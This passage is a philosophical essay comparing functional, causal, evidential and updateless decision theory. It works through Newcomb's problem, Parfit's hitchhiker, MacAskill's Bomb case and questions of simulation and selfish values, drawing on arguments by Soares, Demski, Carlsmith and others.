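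Leong concluded that decision theory should take no position on consciousness. It would work with any list of conscious beings we gave it. Demski was attracted to a bolder view, on which anything that predicts you equally well is equally an instance of you, and equally conscious, whether it simulates your brain or reasons about you. He argued that if a mind does the same calculations to work out where it might be as it does to work out what its choice controls, we have no good reason to treat these as two questions. He admitted that the view was counterintuitive and that he was far from certain of it.

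Leong offered a counterexample. Suppose someone reliable tells you that a box will give the same output as you, so as far as you know, the two outputs must match. The box contains a simple mechanism that always returns "true". Somebody in completely different circumstances might also learn that the same box will match her. If everything linked to a person in this way shares her experiences, the box has both people's experiences at once.

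Demski answered that he meant only that whatever depends on you has you *somewhere* in its computation, perhaps in its past. A transcript of a conversation, for example, has the speakers in its past but isn't conscious. Leong objected that you are only in the past of whoever told you about the box, not in the past of the box itself. Demski then asked how anyone could reliably put an agent in this position. If your informant knows something about your choice that you don't, he has probably watched you make similar choices, in which case an earlier version of you explains the match.

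The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it doesn't give the player much reason to wonder where she is. She comes before every transcript of her conversations, but that gives her no reason to think she might be one.

### "You might be the simulation"

Defenders of FDT sometimes argue that the player can't know whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks each possibility has a 50 percent chance and cares about the real player's winnings. Taking one box then gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 in expectation, and taking both gains 0.5 × $1,000 = $500.

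Leong pointed out that a predictor could run one simulation and use it for any number of identical players. With a million players, the chance of being the simulation is only 1 in 1,000,001, but the simulation's choice determines what is in a million boxes, worth $1 trillion in total. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore still about $1,000,000, compared with about $1,000 from taking both. Demski cites a theorem by Jessica Taylor showing that such calculations always balance for agents without memory.

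*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that we can stipulate an unconscious simulation. The player is conscious, so she would then know that she isn't the simulation. One reader replied that if she can detect this difference and it affects her choice, the simulation will predict her choice poorly.

The reply shows that the player can't profit from her knowledge. Suppose she thinks "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation, so I will take both boxes." An accurate simulation carries out the same steps and returns "both boxes", so she finds box B empty. But by Fallenstein's argument, she is still right that she is not the simulation, because every conscious being who draws that conclusion is right. The player can know that she is the real person even though the forecast depends on what her algorithm returns.

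So the stipulation counts against the claim that she might be the simulation, but FDT doesn't depend on that claim. A follower of CDT does, because without it she has no causal reason to take one box. She could deny that the stipulation is possible, on the grounds that any accurate enough model of a conscious person is itself conscious. That is hard to accept for simple choices, because a three-line model can predict that the player will take one box, and such a model is unlikely to have any experiences.

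### Paying the driver

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver only has to judge whether the stranded hitchhiker will pay once they reach town, which doesn't require simulating her. In Soares's version, she must withdraw $10,000 from a cash machine. Suppose staying alive is worth $1,000,000 to her. She is now safe at the machine, and the driver can't take her back.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what the world is like and what each act would get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. By this principle, the hitchhiker should keep her money.

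Soares denies that a hitchhiker who pays gives up a guaranteed $10,000. He argues that if the driver predicted accurately, "I am in town and I don't pay" was never a possible outcome, any more than "I defect and my exact copy cooperates" was. He imagines someone telling you that you can have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you are going to choose the bonk. You would prefer the cookie, but choosing it would contradict the description of the problem, and you can't say that you would get a cookie until you know what happens when the description is contradicted. In the hitchhiker's case, we know that people who wouldn't pay stay in the desert and die, so she should compare losing $10,000 with dying.

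Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares divides the problem into a case where the driver reasons accurately and a case where he doesn't. Soares says that CDT, EDT and theories like FDT all combine the cases in the same way, so if they disagree about an imperfect predictor, they must already disagree about a perfect one. (He has sketched a proof of this but hasn't had it checked.) For example, a driver who has a 95 percent chance of reasoning correctly, and otherwise does no better than a coin toss, is right 97.5 percent of the time.

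| Driver | Chance | Value of being someone who pays | Value of being someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 95% | $990,000 | $0 |
| Might as well toss a coin | 5% | $495,000 | $500,000 |
| Both cases together | 100% | $965,250 | $25,000 |

Refusing is better by $5,000 if the driver is guessing, and paying is better by $990,000 if he isn't. So the hitchhiker does better as someone who pays if the chance that the driver reasons correctly is above about 0.5 percent.

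Carlsmith objected that a driver who tossed a coin and happened to be right shouldn't count as accurate, because the prediction has to be sensitive to the choice being predicted. He also doubted that we can always replace a predictor who is right 97.5 percent of the time with a mixture of perfect reasoning and guessing. Soares agreed with both points, but thought that we can make this replacement in most simple problems, where it matters only whether the predictor was right and not why.

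Carlsmith's other doubt is more serious. The hitchhiker could accept the division and still refuse to pay. She might reason that since she is already in town, refusing would show that the driver was guessing, and that if he was guessing, she ought to refuse. Soares replied that she is treating the driver's accuracy as something her choice controls. He suspected that somebody could exploit this mistake to take her money, though he hadn't worked out how. He added that someone who reasons this way would expect to die in any future such case, and would pay in advance to become someone who pays the driver.

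It can't all be true that the driver reasoned correctly, that the hitchhiker is in town, and that she doesn't pay. When Soares imagines her refusing, he gives up the claim that she is in town, whereas Carlsmith's hitchhiker gives up the claim that the driver reasoned correctly. Logic alone doesn't determine which claim to give up. Soares remarks that nobody will ever find a person who was accurately predicted, reached town and then refused, which is equally true on both views. If she went by the strength of her evidence, she would keep the claim that she is in town, since she can see the town around her and is only 95 percent sure about the driver.

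Soares's reason for giving it up must be that her arrival depended on what her algorithm returns, whereas the driver's skill did not. FDT already makes this kind of claim about dependence, and talk of contradiction adds no separate argument for it. Carlsmith imagines a critic who denies that she would be in the desert if she didn't pay. Soares accepts that this would be a fair objection to his position, unlike the charge that he gives up guaranteed money.

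A hitchhiker who pays still takes account of the world she sees. MacAskill suggests that judging choices by one's earlier beliefs leads to absurd results. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice. Demski answers that you should use your earlier beliefs to judge a rule for responding to what you learn, and by those beliefs "eat hummus if you turn out to like it" is better than "eat avocado whatever happens". The hitchhiker follows a rule of this kind. She wouldn't give $10,000 to a stranger in a town she had reached by bus. She only refuses to reason that she would be in town whatever she did there.

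In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith suspects that a good decision theory must tell us to follow the policy we would have wanted to commit to from a standpoint that "forgets" some of what we now know, but he finds it extremely unclear which standpoint to use. The hitchhiker forgets that she is in town but remembers that drivers like this one exist. If she forgot about the drivers too, she would have to consider worlds where drivers rescue only people who refuse to pay.

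### Taking the box with the bomb

MacAskill's own example against FDT is called Bomb. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. If you take Left, which contains a bomb, you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note she left you, she says that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left.

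CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. If burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, a person who would take Left even on seeing a bomb loses *D* ÷ 10²⁴ dollars on average, and a person who would take Right loses about $100. Taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than 10²⁶.

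Demski defends taking Left. He thinks that a decision problem should always specify how agents are put into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. If we put a trillion trillion Left-takers through this problem, about one would burn and the rest would each save $100. Demski compares the complaint about the one who burns to a gambler's complaint after losing a very good bet. Another reader compares it to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

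These comparisons omit the important fact that the person looking at the bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't take back his bet and the passengers can't get off the plane. MacAskill isn't persuaded that we should judge her by how well she would do in other possible worlds.

A reader suspected that the horror of burning distorts our judgement, since people reason badly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes the case less disturbing, but a person who can see the fine in Left still has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied instead makes the safe box worse by having it cover you and your living room in glitter. He would count taking Left as cooperation with your past self, not as something that decision theory has to recommend.

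MacAskill also doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it took Left, as anyone would. The predictor should then have predicted Left, so the bomb is there by mistake, and your response to seeing a bomb didn't affect the prediction. In this version UDT recommends Right, which agrees with MacAskill. FDT's strange advice to take Left arises only if the simulation saw a bomb.

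In that version, one reader thought you should take Left because you are almost certainly the simulation. This is true of people who would take Left. Their simulations always see a bomb, and the real people see one only once in a trillion trillion cases, so the odds are a trillion trillion to one that a Left-taker who sees a bomb is a simulation and won't burn. But if someone would take Right, both the simulation and the real person see a bomb, so the chance of being the real person is one half. The argument can therefore reassure only people who would already take Left.

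It also disappears if the predictor used no simulation, or an unconscious one. The same reader thought that if you know the predictor predicted Right without simulating you, you should take Right. He compared this to waking up in the middle of the hitchhiker's journey, after the driver has decided to save you. A follower of FDT can't make this exception if the predictor's reasoning still depended on how her algorithm responds to a bomb, so she has to take Left even though she knows that she is real and will burn.

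The calculation is the same as the hitchhiker's, but it seems worse here, perhaps because almost nobody who would take Left sees the bomb, whereas nearly everyone who would pay the driver sees the town. The hitchhiker's policy suits the kind of world she finds herself in, even though she could save $10,000 there by breaking it. The policy of taking Left suits all but one in a trillion trillion worlds, and a person looking at a bomb has learned that hers is the exception. If she takes Left, she does respond to what she sees, but only by applying a rule that she would have chosen because she almost certainly wouldn't see a bomb.

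### What an algorithm should care about

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raises a second objection to telling the player that she might be the simulation. Decision theory usually assumes that people are self-interested, so if she is the simulation, she has no reason to care about money that a different person will collect outside it.

A reader of MacAskill's essay applied the same thought to Bomb. If you are the simulation, your choice doesn't matter to you, because the simulation ends as soon as you have chosen. If you are the real person, taking Left kills you. So you should take Right. The reader called this being indexically selfish, which means caring about whoever "I" refers to. A UDT agent can't have such values, because her preferences are about whole histories of the world, which don't mark any one person as "me". UDT in effect requires her to care about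 her copies as much as about herself. The reader thought this might be a real problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly do have indexically selfish values.

Another reader pointed out that before she opened her eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left. But if she didn't bind herself and now sees the bomb, she has no selfish reason to act as if she had. The second reader then suggested that she could follow UDT from that moment on, counting only the copies who hadn't bound themselves and had seen the bomb. UDT would then recommend Right. The first reader replied that this would be a different and perhaps alien kind of selfishness, and that she might want to think for a long time before adopting it.

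One defender of FDT accepted that the theory becomes somewhat incoherent for people with selfish values, but thought every other decision rule does too. In an example from the same discussion, somebody copies you and then lets one of the copies choose between having one scoop of ice cream himself and letting the other copy have two. Before the copying, you don't know which copy you will be, so you want the chooser to be generous, since you would then expect one scoop on average instead of half a scoop. After the copying, the chooser wants the single scoop for himself. A selfish follower of CDT changes her mind too, so the trouble seems to come from combining selfishness with copying. The defender's own solution was not to be selfish. If he were in a simulation, he would want the person outside to be happy.

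Wanting that is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from being an algorithm. The two programs in *Can you control the past?* have identical code, yet each can cooperate while wanting money only for itself. Levinstein and Soares describe an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm combined with beliefs and utilities. Two instances can both aim to "get money for whoever is running me", but this aim refers to a different bank account in each. A player with this aim can cooperate with her twin without caring about the twin, but a simulation with the same aim has no bank account to receive the money.

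If she cares about all her instances, she also has to decide whether having more of them is good. A comment on *Can you control the past?* describes five distant rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside. In each occupied room, a copy of the same person writes a whole number on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if its number is within 1 of the number she writes. If her algorithm returns 3, there are people in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it returns 6, only room 5 is occupied, and if it returns 7, all five rooms are empty.

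The algorithm has an output in every case, including the last, and is no worse off if the rooms are empty. A person in one of the rooms may be glad to be alive, but she can't judge from this whether three such people are better than one. To prefer 3 to 7, she has to want there to be somebody in the rooms, and she can't derive that desire from the fact that she is an algorithm.
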